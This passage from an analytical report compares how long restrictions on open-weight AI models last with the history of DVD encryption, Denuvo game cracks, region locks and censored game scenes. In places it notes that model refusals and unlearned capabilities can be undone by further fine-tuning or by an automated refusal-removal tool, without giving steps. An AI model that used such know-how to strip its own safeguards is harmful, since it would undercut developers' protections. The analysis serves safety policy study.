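Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. The forums did become busier, but the cause is less clear. Activity on forum A began to climb in March, before the vote, and the anonymous forum was offline for most of the two weeks before the vote. The closed website had fewer than 50,000 posts by an earlier count, or about 130 a week over its seven years. Its former users are therefore unlikely to account for 737 extra posts a week on one forum. Better and cheaper image models could have produced some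 of the growth even without the law.

The study's data also stop in September 2025, before the law's main tool, a requirement that websites remove reported images, took effect in May 2026. The results therefore cover the threat of prosecution but not the removal requirement. Medeiros and colleagues found forum users discussing the Act and dismissing it, partly because they had seen no arrests. The Act holds liable people who publish the images and sites that host them, but not people who supply adapters or teach others to make them.

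Medeiros and colleagues report that the European Union has taken steps under its AI Act to ban AI nudification apps, which undress people in photographs. The surveys of hubs and forums all collected their data before any such ban applied, so they can't measure its effect on the apps or on the adapters and altered models that people share.

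## Copy protection and how long it holds

Nobody has tracked capability removals across enough open-weight models to say how long they usually last. Copy protection is the best-measured example of a restriction that many users want removed. Film and game companies have used it for decades, and others have recorded how long it takes people to break it.

### Keys that the industry can replace

Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system that used 40-bit keys and had no way to withdraw a leaked key. Programmers broke it completely in 1999. The studios couldn't switch to a better system because new discs had to play on the machines people already owned.

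The Blu-ray successor, AACS (Advanced Access Content System), uses 128-bit keys, and the organisation that runs it can replace them. Each player contains a set of secret device keys. Each disc contains the encrypted film and a table, the media key block. The player combines the two to calculate the media key, without which it can't decrypt the film:

*K*_media = *f*(block on the disc, device keys in the player).

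If someone extracts and publishes one player's device keys, the organisation issues a new block for future discs. The leaked keys produce a wrong answer with the new block, while other players' keys still produce the right one.

Replacing keys doesn't protect discs that people have already bought, because those discs carry the old block and the leaked keys will always decrypt them. Anyone who has decrypted a film can also share the unencrypted file. An open-weight model is like a disc already sold, since its developer can't change the copies people have downloaded.

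### How long Denuvo has held

Denuvo is an Austrian company that sells software of the same name for PC games. It was formed in 2014 when managers bought out the developer of an older copy protection, SecuROM. A game's DRM checks whether the player has bought the game, and Denuvo makes it hard to alter the program to skip that check. A crack is a version of the program altered to run without the protection.

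Most earlier protection failed almost at once. Grimshaw (2010), in *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?*, found that 63 percent of games had been cracked by release day, 84 percent a day later and 92 percent after two days. The sample was small, and Grimshaw's company sold copy protection. The few games that lasted long used schemes that were new at the time. *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* lasted longest, at 422 days. But the first game Grimshaw knew of that used version 8 of SecuROM was cracked the day before it went on sale.

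Denuvo's results have varied much more. The table lists times from Kotaku Australia, TorrentFreak (2018), PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019), DSOGaming and InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

| Release year | Time until a crack appeared |
|---|---|
| 2016 | *Doom*: still protected after six months, when its developer removed Denuvo |
| 2017 | *Resident Evil 7*: 5 days; *Prey*: 8 days |
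| 2018 | *Final Fantasy XV*: same day; *Soulcalibur VI*: 4 days; *Dragon Quest XI*: 13 days; *Assassin's Creed Odyssey*: 36 days; *FIFA 19*: 63 days; *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*: 64 days |
| 2019 | *Rage 2* and *Devil May Cry 5*: same day; *Metro Exodus*: 4 days; *Resident Evil 2* and *Far Cry New Dawn*: 6 days; *Ace Combat 7*: 13 days |
| 2023 | *Hogwarts Legacy*: less than two weeks |
| 2026 | *Pragmata*: about a month |

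In two of the same-day failures, crackers did not need to break Denuvo because they could get an unprotected copy. The one for *Rage 2* was available through its publisher's own store, and one for *Devil May Cry 5* also got out. A developer who released the weights from before a capability removal would be making the same mistake.

Lists of cracked games make copy protection look weaker than it is, because they leave out the games that nobody has cracked. PC Gamer listed six games launched with Denuvo in 2019 that had been cracked, after a median of five days. About a dozen games had launched with Denuvo that year by then. If the others were all uncracked and at least two weeks old, a game's chance of lasting two weeks was about 50 percent. A fair estimate has to count each uncracked game as having lasted at least as long as it has been on sale.

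The most systematic evidence comes from William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, who studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on the online game shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that the protection usually outlasted the first twelve weeks, a much better record than the press lists suggest.

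### What a crack costs the publisher

To estimate how much revenue a crack destroys, Volckmann treated the timing of cracks as a natural experiment, according to TechSpot. If it is more or less random whether a crack arrives in week two or week ten, then the games still uncracked in week two show what a game cracked that week would probably have earned. This avoids comparing cracked games with games that were never cracked, which could mislead because crackers might prefer the games that sell best.

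The evidence that cracks arrive at random is that nothing about a game seemed to predict how soon it would be cracked. heise online's *Games* lists price and user ratings among the factors that made no difference, and TechSpot adds popularity, genre and gameplay.

A game cracked in its first week lost about 20 percent of its total revenue. The loss fell to 5 percent for cracks after six weeks, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports, and was close to zero after twelve. Protection that holds for six weeks therefore prevents about three-quarters of the loss from a first-week crack.

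These figures roughly fit a simple model. If a crack reduces revenue by a share δ in every later week, and *F*(*w*) is the share of a game's total revenue that would normally arrive after week *w*, then a crack in week *w* costs

*L*(*w*) = δ · *F*(*w*).

KitGuru reports an average weekly loss of 19 percent. At that rate, a total loss of 5 percent from a crack at six weeks implies that about 26 percent of the revenue (0.05/0.19) was still to come. If a crack at twelve weeks causes almost no loss, either hardly any revenue was left by then or cracks no longer reduced sales.

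Press reports of the study favour the first explanation and describe sales after twelve weeks as negligible, but other data make that hard to accept. *Revenue Maximization for Consumer Software* (2020) used estimates of game ownership on Steam and found that big releases sell 3 to 10 times as many copies in their first month as in a normal month. Monthly sales of most games then stay roughly constant while the developer supports the game and the price keeps falling. At that rate, 64 to 81 percent of the copies sold over two years would sell after the third month. Even at a quarter of the launch price, those later copies would bring in 30 to 51 percent of the revenue, so a steady 19 percent loss after the third month would cost the publisher 6 to 10 percent of the total.

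The second explanation may therefore matter more. heise online reports that the gap between cracked and intact games narrowed with each week after release. A free copy may be less tempting to somebody who waits a year to buy a game at a discount than to somebody who wants it on the first weekend and can't afford it.

Press coverage also leaves the study's average effect unclear. heise online gives a mean loss of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first twelve weeks. TechSpot instead describes 15 percent as the average share of total revenue that Denuvo protected. These are different quantities, because heise online's is the loss when protection fails and TechSpot's is the benefit of having it.

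### Reviews and player counts as stand-ins for sales

Publishers seldom release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. This doesn't require knowing what share of buyers write reviews. As long as that share stays the same, a 19 percent fall in sales produces a 19 percent fall in reviews.

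The estimate will be wrong if a crack changes *k*. Players dislike Denuvo, and research described in RSM's *Studie* suggested that they rate games with it worse than games without it. Paying customers might be more inclined to complain once pirates can play without Denuvo and they can't. If a crack raised the number of reviews per sale by 5 percent, a true loss of 19 percent would look like one of 15 percent, since 0.81 × 1.05 ≈ 0.85. If customers instead lost interest in reviewing the game, the estimated loss would be too high.

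Player counts include people who bought the game weeks earlier, so they can stay high for a while after sales drop. Neither measure shows what buyers paid, which matters because games are sold at a discount much of the time.

Even so, these stand-ins are far better than the industry's own estimates. In 2018 Irdeto, which had bought Denuvo that January, counted 355,664 illegal downloads of an unprotected sports game in two weeks and put the potential loss at $21,336,283. That figure values each download at $59.99, the full price of a new game, which assumes that everyone who took a free copy would otherwise have bought one. Irdeto also stated that up to 80 percent of such a game's sales come in the first two weeks. TorrentFreak regarded the figures as marketing and noted that they emphasised the short period in which Denuvo usually still worked.

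Publishers behave as though the early weeks matter most. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix use Denuvo for a launch and remove it months later. KitGuru puts the usual delay at around a year, much longer than Volckmann's results justify. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes the study as finding "little justification" for keeping Denuvo beyond three months. After that, publishers may be paying for software that annoys their customers.

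### A handful of crackers

Millions of people would like free games, but at times only one or two have known how to break Denuvo's copy protection. In 2016, according to Kotaku Australia, a Chinese group that had broken several of the first protected games couldn't keep up as the company changed its process. By 2018 a single 21-year-old was repeatedly cracking new versions. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) took this as proof that the product was a poor investment. Denuvo shut the hacker down that year, but other groups soon cracked more games, including some with the latest version. In February 2023 DSOGaming again knew of only one person who could crack Denuvo.

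This may explain why Volckmann found no tendency for popular games to be cracked first. The result seems to contradict the theory that removals fail sooner when more people are motivated to undo them, but *N* in the survival formula counts only people who might succeed, not everyone who wants a copy. If only one cracker is active, *N* stays at one even if a million more players want the game, and whether and when it is cracked depends on what that person feels like working on.

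The study also couldn't compare popular games with truly obscure ones, because publishers only pay for Denuvo when they expect decent sales. TechSpot notes that the timing looked random only for games in which cracking groups had shown some interest. Grimshaw mentions two expansions for *The Sims 2* that had no real crack, although people could already play them illegally through a workaround. A weak protection can therefore last indefinitely if people have an adequate substitute for a crack.

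Crackers also have to do new work for each version of Denuvo, and a crack for one game doesn't work on the next. These frequent changes are more effective because few people have the skill to crack Denuvo, and each can attack only so many games. Open-weight developers gain less from changing their unlearning methods, because the same fine-tuning software works against all of them.

### The collapse in 2026

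In October 2024 a Denuvo manager said that pirates could not play games protected by its software for long periods, "usually until the publisher decides to patch out our solution" (TechPowerUp, 2024). The claim came from the vendor, but it was consistent with the fact that the best-known cracker had stopped publishing by then.

It stopped being true within about eighteen months. Outlook Respawn dates the return of conventional cracking to the end of 2025, when one anonymous person began defeating newer versions of Denuvo. Around the same time, other programmers developed a general bypass, which leaves Denuvo in the game but stops it from working. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported the pirates' announcement that they could play every existing Denuvo game. The last games to be defeated included a *Madden* American football game and a board game based on an anime series, according to OpenCritic's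 *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games*.

The theory predicts this kind of failure when every attempt depends on the same bottleneck. Most games stayed safe while cracking each one took months of expert work. Once somebody found a method that worked on nearly all of them, games that had been protected for years lost their protection at about the same time. The automated program for removing refusals from language models had a similar effect on the supply of altered models, though it replaced a less specialized skill.

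To run the bypass, people have to switch off some of Windows' security features and give software from strangers deep access to their computers. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that some players refuse and wait for a conventional crack instead. The bypass therefore has a high *q*ⱼ in the adoption formula, the loss that comes with the altered copy.

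Conventional cracks were also becoming quicker to produce. The same anonymous cracker released five on a single day in September 2026. InternetUA reports that pirates had depended almost entirely on this person until a second experienced cracker returned that month, and that the protection on *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* failed almost as soon as the game came out. *Pragmata* had gone about a month without a conventional crack. But a publisher worried about its first weeks of sales cares when the first working copy of any kind appears, and in 2026 bypasses were sometimes ready on release day.

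### What stays on a server

Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly responded by making several games contact a server every 14 days. A cracker can try to remove this check, because everything needed to play is still on the player's computer. In 2010, Ubisoft's new online protection lasted 34 days on the strategy game *The Settlers 7*.

Protection holds better when the server supplies part of the game. PC Gamer predicted in 2019 that nobody would crack *The Division 2*, in which players share an online world, because a crack without the company's servers would be difficult or pointless. Pirates would have to build and run a replacement for those servers. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) argued that offline protection eventually fails because the attacker has everything needed to break it.

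When a company turns off a server that a game needs, even people who bought the game can no longer play it unless somebody alters it to work without the server. Some crackers say they do this to preserve games, which makes their work easier to defend publicly than plain piracy.

A model whose weights are public can't depend on a server in this way. Its developer can do something similar by releasing a version without a capability and offering the complete version only as an online service. Knowledge localization would suit this arrangement. But the developer then protects the capability by not publishing it, which doesn't stop people from training the public version further.

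### Suing the people who break it

When only a few people can break a protection, stopping one of them might make a noticeable difference. In September 2026 Denuvo sued the anonymous cracker voices38 in a US federal court over 26 games. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the company can't sue for copyright infringement, because its customers own the copyrights to the games. It is suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools for doing so. The act lets anyone harmed by the bypass sue.

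Denuvo sued a game cracker without knowing their name. It listed a Discord identity, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts, hoping that payment records would identify the person, since a cracker normally has to buy a game before cracking it. It also asked for a court order covering games that don't exist yet. The defendant replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal", and had already cracked more games than the complaint listed.

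Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that one of the groups behind the bypasses announced it was giving up after Denuvo's owner sought a court order to identify the defendant. Losing one of a handful of groups is a setback for pirates, but the copies already in circulation remain available, and the events of 2018 suggest that other crackers may fill the gap.

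The same law would probably do little to stop people from restoring capabilities. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has lawful access to every weight, and filtering doesn't lock anything away. A developer might instead sue for breach of a licence that forbids the change. Early-stage schemes for encrypting a model's parameters look more like a digital lock, so a developer who used one might have a stronger claim under the Act.

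### Where models differ from games

A copy-protected game ships with all its content, so a cracker only has to bypass the protection. Most unlearned models are similar, because the knowledge is still in the weights. A model trained on filtered data is more like a game that shipped without its last level, which somebody would have to build.

Denuvo shows that a lock on a complete game can last longer than a gap in a model that users know how to fill. For years, very few people could break Denuvo. Filling a gap in a filtered model takes more common skills and is often cheap, so filtering holds up better than such a lock only when the missing data is hard to get.

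Game publishers can also keep changing what they sell. A patch can add a new check or close a weakness. It won't reach copies that are already cracked, but pirates will need a new crack to get the latest version. *Revenue Maximization for Consumer Software* notes that big upgrades often boost sales of the original game, so publishers still have sales to protect after launch. A model developer can release an improved model, but nobody has to switch to it.

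The biggest difference between games and models may be how quickly protection loses its value. A game publisher may lose little revenue if Denuvo is cracked after twelve weeks, because the most eager customers have already paid. Demand for models can last much longer. People were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 in large numbers two and a half years after its successor came out, and twelve weeks is about 9 percent of that time. If a capability removal held for only twelve weeks on such a model, most of the people who eventually used it might never encounter the restriction.

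## Region locks and censored games

Region locks and censored editions frustrate paying customers, whereas many people who play cracked games haven't paid for them. Someone who buys a film in New York may be unable to play it at home in Sydney, and a German who pays full price for a violent game may get a version without the blood. These customers can complain openly, and shops can make money by helping them. This makes them more like Perplexity, which announced that it had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer censored questions, than like an anonymous game cracker.

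### Region codes on DVDs

A DVD player plays a film only if the region code on the disc matches the region set in the player. The industry settled on this system in 1997, with the United States in Region 1, Europe and Japan in Region 2, and Australia and Mexico in Region 4. *Regional Lockout* (Elkins, 2015) traces the codes to the way Hollywood sold films. Studios often released a film on video in the US before it opened in cinemas abroad, and they charged different prices in different countries. Neither practice works well if foreign customers can buy the American disc.

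A region code takes nothing out of the film, so the customer only needs a player that ignores the code. Shops in London were selling such players by early 1998, before DVD had officially reached Britain. One European company modified players for $65, and owners of some models could unlock them by pressing a combination of buttons on the remote. Some Australian retailers modified players before selling them and absorbed the cost. The British supermarket chain Tesco sold region-free players and lobbied Warner Home Video to abandon the codes.

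Anyone can copy a crack for a game, but region-free viewing requires someone to alter each model of DVD player or buy one that ignores the codes. That extra work might have kept the practice rare if retailers hadn't made it nearly effortless for customers. Elkins cites the best available figure, a trade newsletter's estimate from 2000 that 75 percent of DVD players in Europe were region-free. It is unclear how the newsletter arrived at this number. The estimate also covers early buyers, who were probably keener than most to import American films, and some of them may never have played a foreign disc. Even if the true share was only half, the lock had stopped working for many customers within about three years.

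Demand was much weaker in the United States, where people usually got the films first. An American newspaper described the 2001 market there for region-free players as small and made up mostly of immigrants, language students and enthusiasts for foreign films. The players and discs used the same system on both sides of the Atlantic, so the contrast supports the prediction that a restriction fails sooner where more people want to undo it. The comparison is imperfect, because American law may also have discouraged shops from selling modified players.

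The U.S. Copyright Office (2006) declined to recommend an exemption that would let people bypass region codes, as it had in 2000 and 2003. It reasoned that the codes were at most an inconvenience, because anyone who wanted to watch foreign discs could cheaply buy a second player or computer drive and set it to the other region instead of bypassing the codes. Only two people had asked for the exemption that year, which is consistent with weak American demand.

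Studios tried to repair the lock by adding another check to some Region 1 discs, meant to stop them from playing in region-free players. They also kept lobbying for the codes. Elkins cites the scholar Brett Christophers, who argues that studios wouldn't have spent the time and money if the codes no longer earned them anything. That seems reasonable, since a lock that most Europeans could avoid might still have delayed some imports, and putting a code on a disc cost the studios very little.

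### Locks on game consoles

Nintendo shaped its early game cartridges differently for different markets, and some owners cut or melted the plastic until foreign cartridges fitted. On Sony's PlayStation, which went on sale in Japan in 1994, each game disc carried an access code that ordinary CD burners couldn't copy, and a chip in the console checked the code before starting the game. The codes differed between markets, so the chip blocked imported discs as well as copied ones.

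A mod chip, a small component fitted inside Sony's console, defeated both the copy check and the region check, so people who wanted free games and people who had legally bought a game abroad had reason to buy the same chip. Sony might have faced less demand for mod chips if it had used separate locks or blocked only copied games. Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose nudity filter also annoyed users who only wanted better pictures of people.

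There are no good figures for how many consoles people modified to play imports. Game Developer published results from a 2005 survey of about 6,000 dedicated Xbox and PlayStation 2 players. Of these, 21 percent played pirated games, and 64 percent of that group, or about 13 percent of everyone surveyed, had fitted mod chips. That 13 percent leaves out people who had a chip only for imports, but the survey covered unusually keen players, and a company that sold copy protection ran it.

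Ip and Jacobs (2004), in *Territorial lockout*, surveyed players and people in the games industry and concluded that region locks were largely ineffective and that the usual justifications for them were insubstantial. Industry workers said, for example, that the difference between European and American television standards, which many players believed was the reason for the locks, played no part. According to Elkins's account of the survey, one developer said that it gave the publisher a single master disc containing every language and region code, and the publisher chose which to use. The survey recorded opinions and did not count modified consoles, so it is better evidence about why the locks existed than about how often people got past them.

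### Stevens v Sony

Eddy Stevens, a small business owner in Australia, sold and fitted PlayStation mod chips in 2001. Sony sued him over the chips under a new law against devices for getting around a "technological protection measure". It didn't sue over the copied games he had also sold. The case depended on what "technological protection measure" meant. The first judge ruled for Stevens in 2002, an appeal court ruled for Sony in 2003, and the country's highest court ruled unanimously for Stevens on 6 October 2005.

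The law defined a protection measure as something designed to prevent or inhibit the infringement of copyright. In the main judgment of *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005), the High Court of Australia held that Sony's lock didn't qualify because it acted too late. A person infringes copyright when they burn the copy, but the console checks for the code only when somebody tries to play the disc. Sony argued that the lock discouraged copying by making the copies useless, but the judges held that a general deterrent wasn't enough.

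The judges were also reluctant to let copyright owners forbid things that were otherwise legal. All sides agreed that someone in Australia could lawfully play a game they had bought in the United States, but Sony's lock prevented it. Australia's competition regulator had raised this concern at the first trial. The judges contrasted Australian law with American law, which protects locks that control access to a work even if they don't prevent copying. Denuvo is now suing a game cracker under that American law.

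Lawyers Weekly's *The chips are down for Sony* (2005) reported that mod chips let Australians play cheaper games from abroad. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Australian High Court rules PlayStation mod chips legal*, a lawyer for Stevens predicted more competition and possibly lower prices. Parliament rewrote the law the following year to comply with a trade agreement with the United States, but kept an exception for region locks on lawfully bought films and games. Australian customers could therefore keep bypassing region locks openly, while people who cracked a game's copy protection had to do so in secret.

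### Why manufacturers dropped the locks

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, let each publisher decide whether to lock its games to a region. Sony did the same with the PlayStation 3 in 2006. Elkins knew of only one publisher that used the option on that console. It locked *Persona 4 Arena* in 2012 because it feared that cheap American copies would flood the Japanese market.

In 2013 Microsoft announced that its next console, the Xbox One, would have region locks and need to connect to the internet every 24 hours. Customers were furious. Sony said its competing PlayStation 4 would have no region locks, and Microsoft abandoned its plan in June, months before either console went on sale. Customers didn't have to break the Xbox One's lock, because they could threaten to buy the rival console instead. Developers of open-weight models face the same threat when users dislike a removal, as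 the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did.

Nintendo left its early portable consoles unlocked, partly because travellers bought them and wanted to buy games while abroad. It later added region locks to the portable 3DS and to the Wii U, a home console. Players campaigned against the locks with petitions and on Nintendo's own social network. Nintendo's next console, the Switch, was region-free, though the company may have had other reasons for dropping the locks.

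Nintendo brought back a narrower restriction with the Switch 2 in 2025. GamesRadar+'s *Japan's "multi-language" Switch 2 costs 20,000 more yen, or $130 more dollars* lists two consoles in Japan, one that works only in Japanese for 49,980 yen and one with 16 languages for 69,980 yen. The restricted console is about 29 percent cheaper. Nintendo Life (2025) suggests that the company was responding to the weak yen, which would otherwise have encouraged foreigners to import consoles from Japan. Both versions play games from any region.

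The language restriction hardly affects the Japanese customers the cheaper console is meant for. Foreigners who can't read Japanese have a reason to undo it, but they can also buy an ordinary Switch 2 in their own countries. People should therefore put less effort into removing it than they put into removing the PlayStation's lock, which stopped customers from playing games they already owned.

Film studios also came to need region codes less. As bootleg copies spread faster, studios began releasing films in many countries at about the same time, so fewer people were waiting for a film they could import. This makes it hard to tell how much modified players contributed to the decline of region locks. A restriction may disappear because people keep undoing it, because customers dislike it, or because its owner no longer gains much from it.

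### Checks on the seller's own servers

A streaming service can check which country a viewer's internet address belongs to before it sends video. Some services also require a payment card from that country. Elkins describes viewers getting around both checks, the first with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a computer somewhere else. Lobato (2016), in *Geoblocking and Global Video Culture*, collects accounts of such workarounds from countries as different as Sweden, Brazil, Iran and Cuba.

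A viewer who uses a VPN to get around a streaming service's region lock is in a weaker position than someone with a modified DVD player. The DVD customer owns both the player and the disc, which will work for as long as the hardware lasts. A streaming company holds the film and can change its checks for every viewer overnight. Each viewer has to keep using a VPN, which may stop working at any time. Publishers have a similar advantage when a game depends on a server.

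Console makers moved some of their restrictions online. Sony's portable PlayStation Vita, for example, played game cards from any country but limited its download store by region. An open-weight model is more like the game card, because people can use it without going through a service its developer controls.

### A scene left on the disc

A publisher can censor a game by disabling a scene but leaving it in the files, or by removing the scene altogether. *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* is an example of the first approach. Its developer, Rockstar Games, had partly built a sex scene that the player could control, then cut it from play but left its code on the disc, along with nude versions of some characters. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), gives the dates.

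The PlayStation 2 version went on sale in October 2004 with an M rating, for players aged 17 and over. The PC version followed on 7 June 2005. Two days later, an independent programmer published a small program called "Hot Coffee" that switched the scene back on. The characters were clothed at first, but an update on 11 June made them nude, using images already on the disc. Within weeks, PlayStation 2 and Xbox owners could also reach the scene with extra hardware or software.

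It took two days to restore the scene on the PC, but nearly eight months had passed since the first discs containing it went on sale. The most likely explanation is that PC games are easier to inspect and alter than console games. Somebody may also have studied the PlayStation 2 disc beforehand and waited for the PC version. Either way, the months without a restoration were poor evidence that the scene was safely hidden.

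On 20 July, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the industry body that rates games in North America, changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only. ESRB (2005) acknowledged that Rockstar had never meant players to reach the scene, but said that the hidden content and the wide availability of the program had seriously undermined the original rating. The FTC (2006) noted that most retailers decided not to sell the game with the new label. The publisher, Take-Two, put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

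Rockstar also released a patch to disable Hot Coffee. Parents could install it to block the scene, but anyone who wanted the scene could choose not to. In September 2005 the companies released a new edition without the scene, but people who owned the original discs still had it.

The ESRB then required publishers to either delete relevant content from the finished disc or disclose it, even if players were never supposed to see it. Before the rule, disabling a scene was easier than deleting it, because deleting part of a game can break something else. Afterwards, leaving the scene in the files risked a harsher rating. No rating body asks developers of open-weight models what knowledge remains in a model after unlearning.

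### Content that isn't on the disc

Publishers often change a game for one country and sell the original elsewhere. In the German edition of *Half-Life* (1998), robots replaced the human soldiers whom players shoot. German adults who wanted the soldiers back could import a foreign copy, so nobody had to recreate them. Valve, the developer, offered the uncut version to German owners nearly two decades later.

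Region locks can make this kind of censorship harder to avoid. Studios designed DVD region codes to protect prices and release dates, but Yu's *Region Codes and the Territorial Mess* lists censorship among the areas where the codes had unintended consequences, and proposes a legal right to bypass them. Elkins cites research on Romania, where altering DVD players to play discs from any region was an important way to see uncensored films.

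Some publishers offer the removed content themselves. Many Japanese visual novels, which are illustrated stories that the player reads and sometimes steers, include sex scenes. When *Nekopara Vol. 1* came to Steam in December 2014, its publisher sold a version there without those scenes and the complete version through another shop. Other publishers have supplied a patch that adds the missing scenes. These publishers cut the scenes to satisfy a shop's rules and have no wish to keep adult customers from the original.

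In the remaining case, the content is missing from every edition. Australia's classification board refused to approve *Fallout 3* in 2008 because characters could use morphine. The developer, Bethesda, renamed the drug "Med-X" in all countries, so importing a foreign copy didn't restore the original name. But players who minded could change it back by editing a few words of text.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Konami cut a sequence from *Metal Gear Solid 2* in which a giant vessel crashes into Manhattan. The original footage apparently never became public. Fans know roughly what happened in the scene, but they would have to animate it themselves to recreate it, and the result would still be their own version.

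| Game | What happened to the content | Who brought it back | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* | Disabled but left on the disc | An independent programmer | Two days on PC; nearly eight months from the first release |
| *Half-Life*, German edition | Replaced for one country | Customers who imported the original; later Valve | As long as it took to import a copy; nearly two decades for Valve |
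| *Nekopara Vol. 1* | Left out of one shop's edition | The publisher | Little or no delay |
| *Fallout 3* | Renamed in every country | Players | Unclear, but the work was trivial |
| *Metal Gear Solid 2* | Cut before release | Apparently nobody | Not restored |

### How far the comparison with models goes

Disabled game content resembles unlearned knowledge, which is often still in the model. The Hot Coffee mod restored the scene exactly as Rockstar had left it, however, whereas retraining may recover only part of what a model knew. It is also easier to find out what a game still contains, because a programmer can search its files for unused pictures and code. Nobody can yet read a list of facts out of a model's weights.

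Imported foreign copies of *Half-Life* were an almost perfect substitute for the German edition because they were the same game without the changes made for Germany. Models rarely have such a close substitute. Someone who returns to an older image model to draw nudes gives up the newer model's improvements, and a rival model may not work with their existing adapters.

Content that is absent from every edition resembles knowledge filtered out of a model's training data. In both cases, the difficulty of restoring it depends on what is missing. Changing "Med-X" back to "morphine" is easy, and so is teaching a small model the vocabulary of medical articles. Filtering is weaker than the comparison suggests, though, because fans who want a missing scene have to create it, while someone restoring a model's knowledge can train it on existing documents. The *Metal Gear Solid 2* footage is a closer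 match for a capability that depends on data only a few laboratories hold.

These games can't show what share of censored content people eventually restore, because working patches are far better documented than abandoned ones. Publishers also cut scenes that the public never hears about, so nobody tries to restore them.
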